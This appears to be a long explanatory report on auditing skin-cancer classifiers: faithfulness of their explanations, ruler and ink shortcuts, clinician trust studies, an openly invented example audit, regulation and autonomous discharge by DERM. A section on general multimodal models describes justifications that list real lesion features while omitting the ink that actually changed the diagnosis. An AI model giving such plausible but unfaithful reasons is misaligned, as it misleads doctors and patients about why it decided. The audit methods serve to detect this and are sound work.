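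The ten characteristics differ from the ABCDE criteria and include thick lines, grey patterns, several types of blood vessel together, and black dots at the edge. Some depend on uneven placement, such as streaks along only part of the edge, but general asymmetry is not among them. The study's supplement lists an asymmetric combination of patterns or colours as a characteristic of moles when no melanoma characteristic is present, on the grounds that asymmetry without a more specific sign isn't enough to diagnose melanoma. An auditor can therefore see from the published rule, without running any tests, that this system departs from both ABCD rules.

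The labels may also leak information about the diagnosis. One mole characteristic, "melanoma simulator", is for benign moles that look like melanomas, and it overlaps with two melanoma characteristics, grey patterns and white areas. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis when they labelled the images, so they could call a grey area a "grey pattern" in a melanoma and part of a "melanoma simulator" in a mole. To reproduce those labels, the network would have to learn something about the diagnosis as well as the colour grey. To check for this, dermatologists who didn't know the diagnoses would have to relabel the grey areas, because rounding the scores would not reveal it.

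On 200 test lesions, half of them melanomas, the system had a balanced accuracy of 81%. An ordinary network of the same design, trained directly on the diagnoses, had 80%. Chanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven other network designs, and across all eight the explainable version did better in six, tied in one and did worse in one. They conclude that a network can explain its diagnoses without losing accuracy. The result is encouraging, but one percentage point is two lesions. Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points either way, so the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

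They also report that the explainable network relied less on the surrounding skin. Its Grad-CAM maps were on average 35.9 times as hot inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. But its training penalised heat maps that didn't match the regions the dermatologists had outlined, and this penalty had ten times the weight of the one for wrong characteristics. Because training pushed the maps towards the lesion, they are weak evidence that the network stopped using the background.

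Adding rulers to the images gives more independent evidence. Chanda and colleagues placed two rulers that were common in the training images onto 196 test images. The first ruler changed the explainable network's output by 0.001 on average and the ordinary network's by 0.006. The second ruler changed them by 0.018 and 0.032, respectively.

This comparison probably makes the explainable network look less sensitive to rulers than it is, because Chanda and colleagues averaged its scores for all the characteristics before measuring the change. If a ruler raised one of ten scores by 0.10 and didn't affect the others, the average would rise by only 0.01, yet that one score might supply the second of the two characteristics needed for a melanoma diagnosis. Counting how many diagnoses changed would be fairer. The test also used only two rulers, which is too few given that Winkler and colleagues found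 that the effects of six scale bars were very different.

### What explanations did to doctors' decisions

Chanda and colleagues then tested the system on 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Each clinician judged the same 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three phases at least two weeks apart. One lesion appeared twice as a check on consistency.

The clinicians had no help in the first phase and saw the system's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the characteristics it had detected, described in words, with the relevant part of the lesion outlined. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected coloured heat maps because these hid the lesion.

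For each lesion, the clinicians chose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)". A nevus is a mole. The clinicians also rated their confidence and their trust in the system from 1 to 10.

| Measure | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas called melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Moles called moles | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
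| Melanomas chosen for removal, under either diagnosis | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Moles left in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Average confidence | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Average trust in the system | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.34). Removal decisions matter most to patients, and with explanations the clinicians chose to remove almost exactly the same share of melanomas as before and a slightly larger share of the moles.

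Confidence and trust did rise significantly, by an average of 12.25% and 17.52% according to Chanda and colleagues. In the table, however, each average rises by only about 3.5%. The difference probably comes from averaging the percentage change for each image. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean rating is still 6.

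The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Every clinician saw the explanations last, after judging the same lesions twice, and no comparison group saw the plain diagnosis again in the third phase. Familiarity with the lesions or the system could explain some of the extra confidence and trust.

Clinicians' trust also did not rise with the strength of the evidence. The screen showed whether the system had strong or weaker evidence for each characteristic, but average trust was 6.95 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't.

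Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from the explanations, though the correlation was only 0.2. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy when shown the diagnosis without explanations, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. This group had only seven clinicians, so the result could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test explanations on beginners before assuming that beginners need them most.

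There is little other evidence on how doctors respond to explanations. Chanda and colleagues mention one earlier large study in dermoscopy, in which participants mostly ignored the explanations.

### When checking the reason gives no protection

The rise in agreement with wrong answers, from 63.0% to 67.9%, was not statistically significant. Each clinician saw only about three wrong answers, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The plausible range for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. At the estimated rise of 4.8 points, clinicians would accept about nine more wrong answers from a system that made 190 errors in 1,000 lesions.

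That result came from a system whose explanations are tied to its diagnosis. Unfaithful explanations could do more harm, because a careful doctor could check them and still miss the classifier's error. Suppose ink on the skin leads a classifier to call a mole melanoma. In a system that counts characteristics, the ink can change the diagnosis only by making the network report a characteristic that isn't there, such as a grey pattern. The doctor looks for the grey, sees none and becomes suspicious.

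Now suppose the classifier works directly from the image, while a separate formula measures the lesion. The mole is described in the report as "asymmetric, three colours". The doctor confirms both features and becomes more confident in the diagnosis, although the classifier based it on the ink in the image. The doctor would have confirmed the same features even if the diagnosis were wrong.

A false reassurance is worse. Some early melanomas are symmetric and uniform in colour. If a coloured patch beside such a melanoma led the classifier to call it benign, a report of "symmetric, one colour" would again be true, and the doctor might send the patient home.

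Chanda and colleagues found some evidence that doctors trust reasons that resemble their own. When clinician and system both diagnosed melanoma, trust tended to be higher the more the system's listed characteristics overlapped with those the clinician had chosen in the first phase (correlation 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The system's most common explanation for moles was "melanoma simulator", which one annotator had chosen for most of them and many clinicians disputed. An explanation can therefore gain trust by being plausible, even if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its diagnosis.

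### Reading the criteria from a finished network

ExAID, which Adriano Lucieri and colleagues published in 2022, uses concept vectors to explain individual diagnoses. The 2020 study of dermatologists' concepts used the same method to describe a network as a whole. ExAID produces text that names the concepts a lesion shows.

Such a system doesn't calculate its diagnosis from the concepts. The vectors show what the network's activity encodes, so a statement like "the lesion is asymmetric" may be correct even if the diagnosis depends on something else. According to Chanda and colleagues, ExAID's developers used about 7,500 images of moles and melanomas for the diagnosis but only 1,023 lesions, all from PH2 and Derm7pt, for the concepts. Any vector for asymmetry would have to come from PH2, whose vectors were weaker in the 2020 study. Chanda and colleagues also note that ExAID's developers did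 not test its effect on dermatologists.

### A report written from separate measurements

*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (December 2025) describes a system called CEFM, which combines the second and third arrangements. It produces its report in four steps:

1. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, turns the photograph into a list of numbers.
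2. Formulas measure asymmetry, border and colour from a segmentation mask. CEFM leaves out dermoscopic structures because there are too few detailed expert labels.
3. A small classifier makes the diagnosis from a converted version of the transformer's numbers.
4. The software sorts the measurements into five levels of severity, and an image-text model adds phrases that seem to match the picture, such as "blue-gray areas". DeepSeek, a language model, turns all this into a report.

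To link the measurements to the diagnosis, the developers train the conversion in the third step before they train the classifier. They train it to place a lesion's image numbers close to that lesion's measurements and far from those of other lesions. This makes the converted numbers more likely to encode asymmetry, border and colour. The classifier may still not use that information, or it may use other information from the photograph that remains after the conversion. The measurements also have the faults described earlier.

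CEFM had an accuracy of 92.8% and an AUC of 0.961. In the developers' comparison of ordinary networks, the vision transformer alone reached 94.3% and 0.972. If both results come from the same images, linking the model to the criteria slightly reduced its accuracy.

Three dermatologists rated the system's interpretability at 4.60 out of 5 on average. The ratings are useful evidence that the reports are clear and plausible, but they can't show that the reports are faithful, because a doctor can't tell from a report what the classifier used. DeepSeek doesn't have that information either. It receives the severity levels and the matching phrases, so it can describe the lesion well and still give the wrong reason for the diagnosis.

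To test this, an auditor could overwrite the asymmetry level before it reaches DeepSeek. The report will probably change, but the diagnosis can't, because the classifier doesn't receive that level. The auditor could then add ink or a ruler to the photograph. If the diagnosis changes and the report still lists the same lesion features as reasons, the report omits the cause of the change.

### Asking a general model for its reasons

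A general multimodal model can give a diagnosis and a justification in one answer, which makes the two seem more closely connected. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it. If the answer begins with "malignant", the reasons that follow can't have caused that word. If the reasons come first, they can influence the diagnosis, but so can everything else the model has taken from the image.

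The justification can also be medically wrong, as in the Lingshu-32B answer described earlier. A doctor would catch that mistake, but would find it harder to spot a justification that lists real features of the lesion and omits the ink beside it. Such an omission could plausibly happen, given how OpenFlamingo responded to purple dots in the tests by Janizek and colleagues.

The auditor can test for such omissions with matched pictures:

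- Ask for a diagnosis and reasons for each lesion, with and without ink.
- Ask about the unmarked picture several times, to see how often the diagnosis changes by chance.
- Where ink changes the diagnosis more often than chance would, count how many of the justifications mention it.

Suppose adding ink marks to pictures of 200 moles changes the model's answer from benign to malignant for 40 of them, while asking again about the unmarked pictures changes it for only two. If only four of the 40 justifications mention ink, most of the other 36 must omit the cause of the change. Asking the model whether ink affected its answer wouldn't resolve this, because that reply would also need testing.

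When the model writes its reasons before its diagnosis, the auditor can also edit them, for example by changing "asymmetric, several colours" to "symmetric, one colour", and let the model continue from there. If the diagnosis stays the same, that suggests it didn't depend on the stated reasons. If it changes, the model can use the written text, but the original text may still not describe what the model took from the image.

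### DEXI: a score with features beside it

Dermoscopy Explainable Intelligence (DEXI) is a commercial tool in an imaging system made by Canfield Scientific. It scores each lesion from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be cancer. HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) reports that DEXI's developers trained it on more than 66,000 skin images, and that it also identifies features that contributed to the score, such as asymmetry, border and colour.

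An audit could test that last claim. In October 2026, doctors at the Mayo Clinic published a study of DEXI covering 261 biopsied lesions from 178 patients. The results reported by HealthDay (2026) all concern the score, which averaged 2.5 for benign lesions, 6.0 for the 14 melanomas and 7.8 for other skin cancers. With a cut-off of 3.0, sensitivity was 93.7% and specificity was 75%. None of these results shows whether the displayed features were correct or whether they affected the score.

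Even for the score, the study is weak evidence about melanoma. The 93.7% sensitivity covers all 79 cancers in HealthDay's breakdown, only 14 of which were melanomas, and corresponds to five missed cancers. DEXI could have found anywhere from nine of the 14 melanomas (64%) to all of them, depending on how many of the missed cancers were melanomas. UA.News' *Mayo Clinic assesses AI for skin biopsy decisions* adds that DEXI was less accurate on early melanomas and severely atypical moles.

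A larger study suggests that melanomas are indeed harder to identify than other skin cancers. Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Canfield, tested DEXI version 2.1 on high-risk patients in Barcelona in *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*. The AUC was 0.938 for separating all cancers from benign lesions but 0.891 for separating 117 melanomas from 2,878 moles. DEXI found 77.8% of the melanomas with a cut-off of 2.5 and 64.1% with one of 3.5, so the Mayo cut-off of 3.0 would have found a percentage between the two. Most of these melanomas had not grown below the outer layer of skin, which may have made them harder to recognise.

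One melanoma that DEXI missed had shown a subtle change at its border on total-body photographs. The warning sign was evolution, which a score from a single picture can't reflect. This study also tested only the score, not the displayed features.

In *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues reviewed several commercial and experimental products and found limited independent validation of DEXI and limited public information about its training data. They describe a similar gap for Moleanalyzer-pro, the classifier in Winkler's ruler study. It combines its analysis with heat maps and rule-based criteria. Its developers have published evidence on its diagnoses but little on its explanations.

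A product may display a lesion's asymmetry even if its risk score depends little on it. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* compared measured features with the average risk ranking from the top 500 entries in a 2024 ISIC competition. The correlation was 0.07 for asymmetry, 0.18 for border irregularity, 0.34 for colour variation and −0.55 for hue, with redder lesions ranked as riskier. These models are not DEXI, they used ordinary photographs instead of dermoscopic images, and a weak correlation doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. But if a product showed an asymmetry reading beside a score from a model like these, the reading would describe the lesion and explain very little about the score.

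An auditor could test DEXI's display without knowing how the network works, if the system accepts edited images. When the display lists asymmetry as a contributor, making the lesion more symmetric should lower the score more than a control cut does. The same edit should lower the score less for equally asymmetric lesions where the display doesn't list asymmetry.

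## Combining the tests into a verdict

The tests described so far measure different things, and their results often conflict. An auditor has to combine them into a finding that someone can act on. The example below uses an invented classifier and invented results to show how this might work.

### An invented audit

A hospital wants to use a classifier as a second opinion on dermoscopic images of moles and melanomas. The developer says it "follows the ABCDE criteria". The classifier calls a lesion melanoma if it puts the probability of melanoma above 50%. The auditor has access to the network and to 200 images from the hospital, half melanomas and half moles. None of the images contains a ruler.

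Before testing, the auditor replaces the developer's claim with the narrower claim that more asymmetry, a more irregular outline or more varied colour raises the melanoma score. Of the five claims set out earlier, this covers the ones about dependence and direction but not the one about weighting.

The auditor also fixes two rules. A feature counts as used if editing it flips significantly more decisions than a control edit does, at the 1% level. A negative result counts only if the same edit works on a positive control, here a copy of the classifier trained to use that feature. The audit then has four steps:

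1. Train a simple second model to read each feature from the network's internal activity, and test it on new lesions.
2. Check whether the score varies with each criterion among lesions with the same diagnosis and a similar size.
3. Edit all 200 images to make the lesion symmetric, smooth its outline, give it a single hue or add a ruler, and make a control version of each edit.
4. Repeat the edits on the positive controls.

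| Feature | Encoded | Used (decisions flipped by the edit and by its control) | Direction | Control passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Yes, AUC 0.84 | Yes, 34 and 8 | More asymmetry raises the melanoma score | Yes |
| Border irregularity | Yes, AUC 0.79 | Yes, 25 and 7 | More irregularity raises it | Yes |
| Colour variation | Yes, AUC 0.88 | Not shown, 6 and 5 | Unknown | No |
| Diameter | Not tested, because the images have no scale | – | – | – |
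| Evolution | Not possible with one image | – | – | – |
| Ruler | Yes, AUC 0.97 | Yes, 18 and 2 | A ruler raises it | Yes |

Removing colour variation flipped 6 of 200 decisions, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. But the control edit, which shifted the lesion's colours without reducing their number, flipped 5. The test also failed on the positive control, a copy of the classifier trained to recognise lesions with several colours. Removing colour variation flipped only 11 of the copy's decisions, against 8 for the control edit. Giving a lesion a single hue left its light and dark patches in place, and the copy could still use those. The audit therefore can't establish whether the classifier uses colour.

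Adding a ruler flipped 18 decisions, or 9%, with an interval of about 5.8% to 13.8%. A plain strip of the same size flipped 2. The ruler and colour edits are not equally strong, so their flip rates of 9% and 3% do not show that rulers matter three times as much as colour.

All 18 flips went from benign to melanoma. Fourteen of the lesions were moles, and four were melanomas that the classifier had missed. The ruler therefore raised sensitivity from 84% to 88% and lowered specificity from 82% to 68%. Someone who looked only at sensitivity would have thought the ruler helped.

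The auditor also took 60 other correctly diagnosed melanoma images that already contained a ruler and painted skin over the ruler. The classifier then called five of them benign (8%, with an interval of about 4% to 18%). It might miss these patients' cancer in a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

The verdict is "uses asymmetry and border, reliance on colour not shown, ruler shortcut present". Reporting only a pass would omit the ruler shortcut, and reporting only a fail would omit the good evidence on asymmetry and border and leave the developer to guess what to repair. A score such as "two criteria out of three" would be the same whether the ruler flipped 18 decisions or 100.

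### When the tests disagree

Of the three criteria, the network encoded colour best, yet removing colour hardly changed the decisions. If the positive control had passed, this would suggest that the network contains information about colour but makes little use of it. The developer would not need to repair the classifier, but would have to stop claiming that it relies on colour.

In the second step of the audit, however, the classifier's score rose with the number of colours among melanomas of similar size (partial correlation 0.17). When a score tracks a feature in unedited images but does not change when that feature is edited, the classifier is often responding to a different feature that occurs alongside it. For example, lesions with more colours might also have more irregular pigment networks, which recolouring leaves in place. The auditor can test this by holding the suspected feature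 fixed, as was done earlier with lesion size.

Another explanation is that the classifier uses several overlapping clues and can work without any one of them. The auditor can test this by removing two criteria together. Making the lesions symmetric flipped 34 decisions and recolouring them flipped 6, so if the two edits acted separately, applying both would flip at most about 40. If applying both flipped 55, colour would affect the classifier's decisions when asymmetry was missing.

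None of this can be settled while the positive control fails, and more images wouldn't help. With 800 images and the same 3% rate, the interval would narrow to about 2.0% to 4.4%, but the edit still wouldn't remove colour variation. The auditor needs a better edit, perhaps one that evens out brightness as well as hue, and should try it on the positive control first.

An edit can also change many decisions even though the second model can't read the criterion from the network's activity. In that case, the edit is better evidence if its control edit has little effect, because a simple second model can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. Edits also outweigh heat maps, for the reasons given earlier.

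### What each result should trigger

| Result | Response | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| The test could not have detected the feature, or the interval is too wide to be useful | Improve the test or collect more data, and make no claim until then | Colour variation |
| The classifier uses a shortcut that its training images taught it | Retrain it and repeat every test | Ruler |
| The fault appears only under conditions that the clinic can avoid | Permit a narrower use | Accept only images without a ruler |
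| The fault could cause missed melanomas that nobody would catch | Refuse the use | Discharging patients without a clinician's review |

The hospital could ban rulers from its images while the developer retrains the network. That would prevent the extra false alarms, but the classifier would miss the five melanomas that it detected only when a ruler was in the image. The hospital would need to measure sensitivity again on images without rulers and might have to lower the cut-off.

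The right response also depends on how the hospital uses the classifier's answer. The hospital could reasonably use the classifier with a warning about rulers if a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, but the same fault is a good reason to refuse it if a benign result sends the patient home.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

CLEAR Derm, a checklist from an ISIC working group, covers what researchers should report about the data, technique, technical assessment and intended application of a dermatology AI system. An auditor could learn a lot about likely shortcuts from a full report, but the checklist does not set a standard for which features a model may use.

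In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) contains its latest order on devices that help trained physicians to assess suspicious skin lesions. The order took effect on 24 April 2026. It moved these devices out of the FDA's strictest class, so manufacturers no longer need full premarket approval, but it attached conditions:

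- Sensitivity must exceed 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify another figure on clinical grounds.
- Clinical testing must cover the relevant range of ages, body sites and skin types.
- The label must describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and any groups for whom the device may work less well.
- The manufacturer must collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough.

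None of these four conditions requires evidence about which image features the device uses, though an auditor could use the description of the training patients to look for likely shortcuts. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought there was too little information to set adequate conditions, and some wanted developers to disclose more about how they build the algorithms. The FDA disagreed, partly because the order covers only adjunctive use, in which a physician considers the device's output alongside other evidence. It accepts that standalone use would carry greater risks. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for devices used by physicians without training in skin cancer, and limits those devices to giving a second opinion on a lesion the physician has already picked out.

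The agency's broader advice on AI, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026.

Retraining after an audit can also have regulatory consequences. The *Federal Register* order notes that a manufacturer must resubmit a cleared algorithm for review if it changes the algorithm substantially enough. The manufacturer can reduce this burden by agreeing on planned changes with the agency in advance, as described in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

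The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. It does not specifically require an explanation of how a classifier reached a diagnosis. Some certified products show explanations anyway, but their certification may be little guide to the quality of those explanations. Lenoir and colleagues list Moleanalyzer-pro as a certified class IIa (middle-risk) medical device and found no public detail on how far its certification covers the heat maps and other explanations.

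The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes somewhat further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in October 2026. Even when they do, clear instructions about what a score means might help providers meet them without testing whether the score depends on the lesion's asymmetry or on a ruler in the photo.

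### DERM: discharge without a clinician's review

The gap matters most where software acts on its own. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses patients in England whose family doctor has urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use, describes the process in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

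NICE approved DERM for three years on condition that its maker, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. It asks for data on accuracy, the number of referrals and how many lesions are eligible, but not for tests of image features. It also recommends that a clinician review the results of people with black or brown skin, since little of the evidence comes from them. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes these safeguards as guidance that hospitals can consider locally.

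*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that DERM would go live that autumn in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England, covering another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts already used it. Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers.

HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of two hospitals that used AI autonomously to manage 8,391 patients. It does not name the system, but Skin Analytics says that DERM is the only AI certified to discharge patients on its own. In the study, 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. The software classified 37% of cases as suitable for discharge at one hospital and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged without a clinician's review. The researchers estimate that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians'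 time compared with face-to-face care. They describe missed cancers as rare and found no harm within the available follow-up.

The company's monitoring data are much larger. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, covers 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a confirmed outcome. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 96.9%, so it missed about 59 of 1,889 melanomas.

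Stanciuc gives the company's figure that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". McLauchlan and colleagues show that this is the negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled benign that were free of cancer. For melanoma alone it was 99.9%. These figures are high partly because most referred lesions are harmless. Only 2.1% of the lesions with a known outcome were melanomas, so a system that labelled every lesion benign would score 97.9% for melanoma. DERM does far better, missing about one melanoma per 1,000 discharges instead of 21, although the difference between 97.9% and 99.9% looks small.

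DERM recognised 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists had diagnosed by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that were biopsied. A later version, DERM+, performed similarly on lesions that doctors had chosen for biopsy. In that study, reported by HealthDay (2026), it correctly cleared 24.4% of the lesions that were not cancer and found 93.7% of melanomas.

### What a feature audit would add to outcome data

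Outcome data should carry more weight than a feature audit in deciding whether DERM is safe, because some melanomas do not meet the ABCDE criteria. But an audit could answer some questions that the outcome data leave open.

One open question is why DERM and the dermatologists flagged the same benign lesions as suspicious. They may have responded to the same medical signs, or DERM may have learned to detect traces of a doctor's concern, such as ink or a ruler. The second explanation is less likely because NHS staff usually photograph the lesion before a dermatologist sees it, but a family doctor might already have marked the skin. Adding ink and rulers to a few hundred images would test this explanation directly.

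An audit could also give an earlier warning. Suppose the new hospitals use a different lens, which doubles the rate of missed melanomas from one to two per 1,000 discharges. A hospital would need complete follow-up of about 10,000 discharged lesions to have an 84% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The two hospitals in the October study discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 patients in total, so at DERM's usual rate they would expect only two or three missed melanomas, and misses could fairly have been called "rare" at either rate. An auditor could instead photograph 200 lesions with both lenses and compare the results before any patient went home.

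Autonomous use also weakens the outcome data. In the company's monitoring, a dermatologist reviewed every lesion a second time. When DERM discharges a patient alone, nobody makes that check, and a missed melanoma is found only if the patient returns. The second review could also miss errors, because the dermatologist's opinion served as the correct answer for lesions judged benign and not biopsied. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a mole, it would count as a correct discharge. Independently examining a random sample of discharged patients would help with both problems.

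Second reviews could supply useful test images. NICE cites a study at two NHS trusts in which reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. The reviewers may have been cautious, or they may have seen features that DERM does not use. If the overturned lesions were more asymmetric than the rest, an auditor could edit the images to make the lesions symmetric and check whether DERM's output changed. The auditor could examine the 59 missed melanomas in the same way.

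In all these tests, the auditor would count changes between "discharge" and "review", because a change from melanoma to another cancer still sends the case to a dermatologist. The system in the October study checks image quality before diagnosing, so the auditor should also report how many edited images the system rejects.

A new product would need its own audit. Skin Analytics (2026) has launched DERM Zero, which makes autonomous decisions from ordinary smartphone photographs rather than dermoscopic images. Even a thorough audit of DERM would therefore be weak evidence about which features DERM Zero uses.
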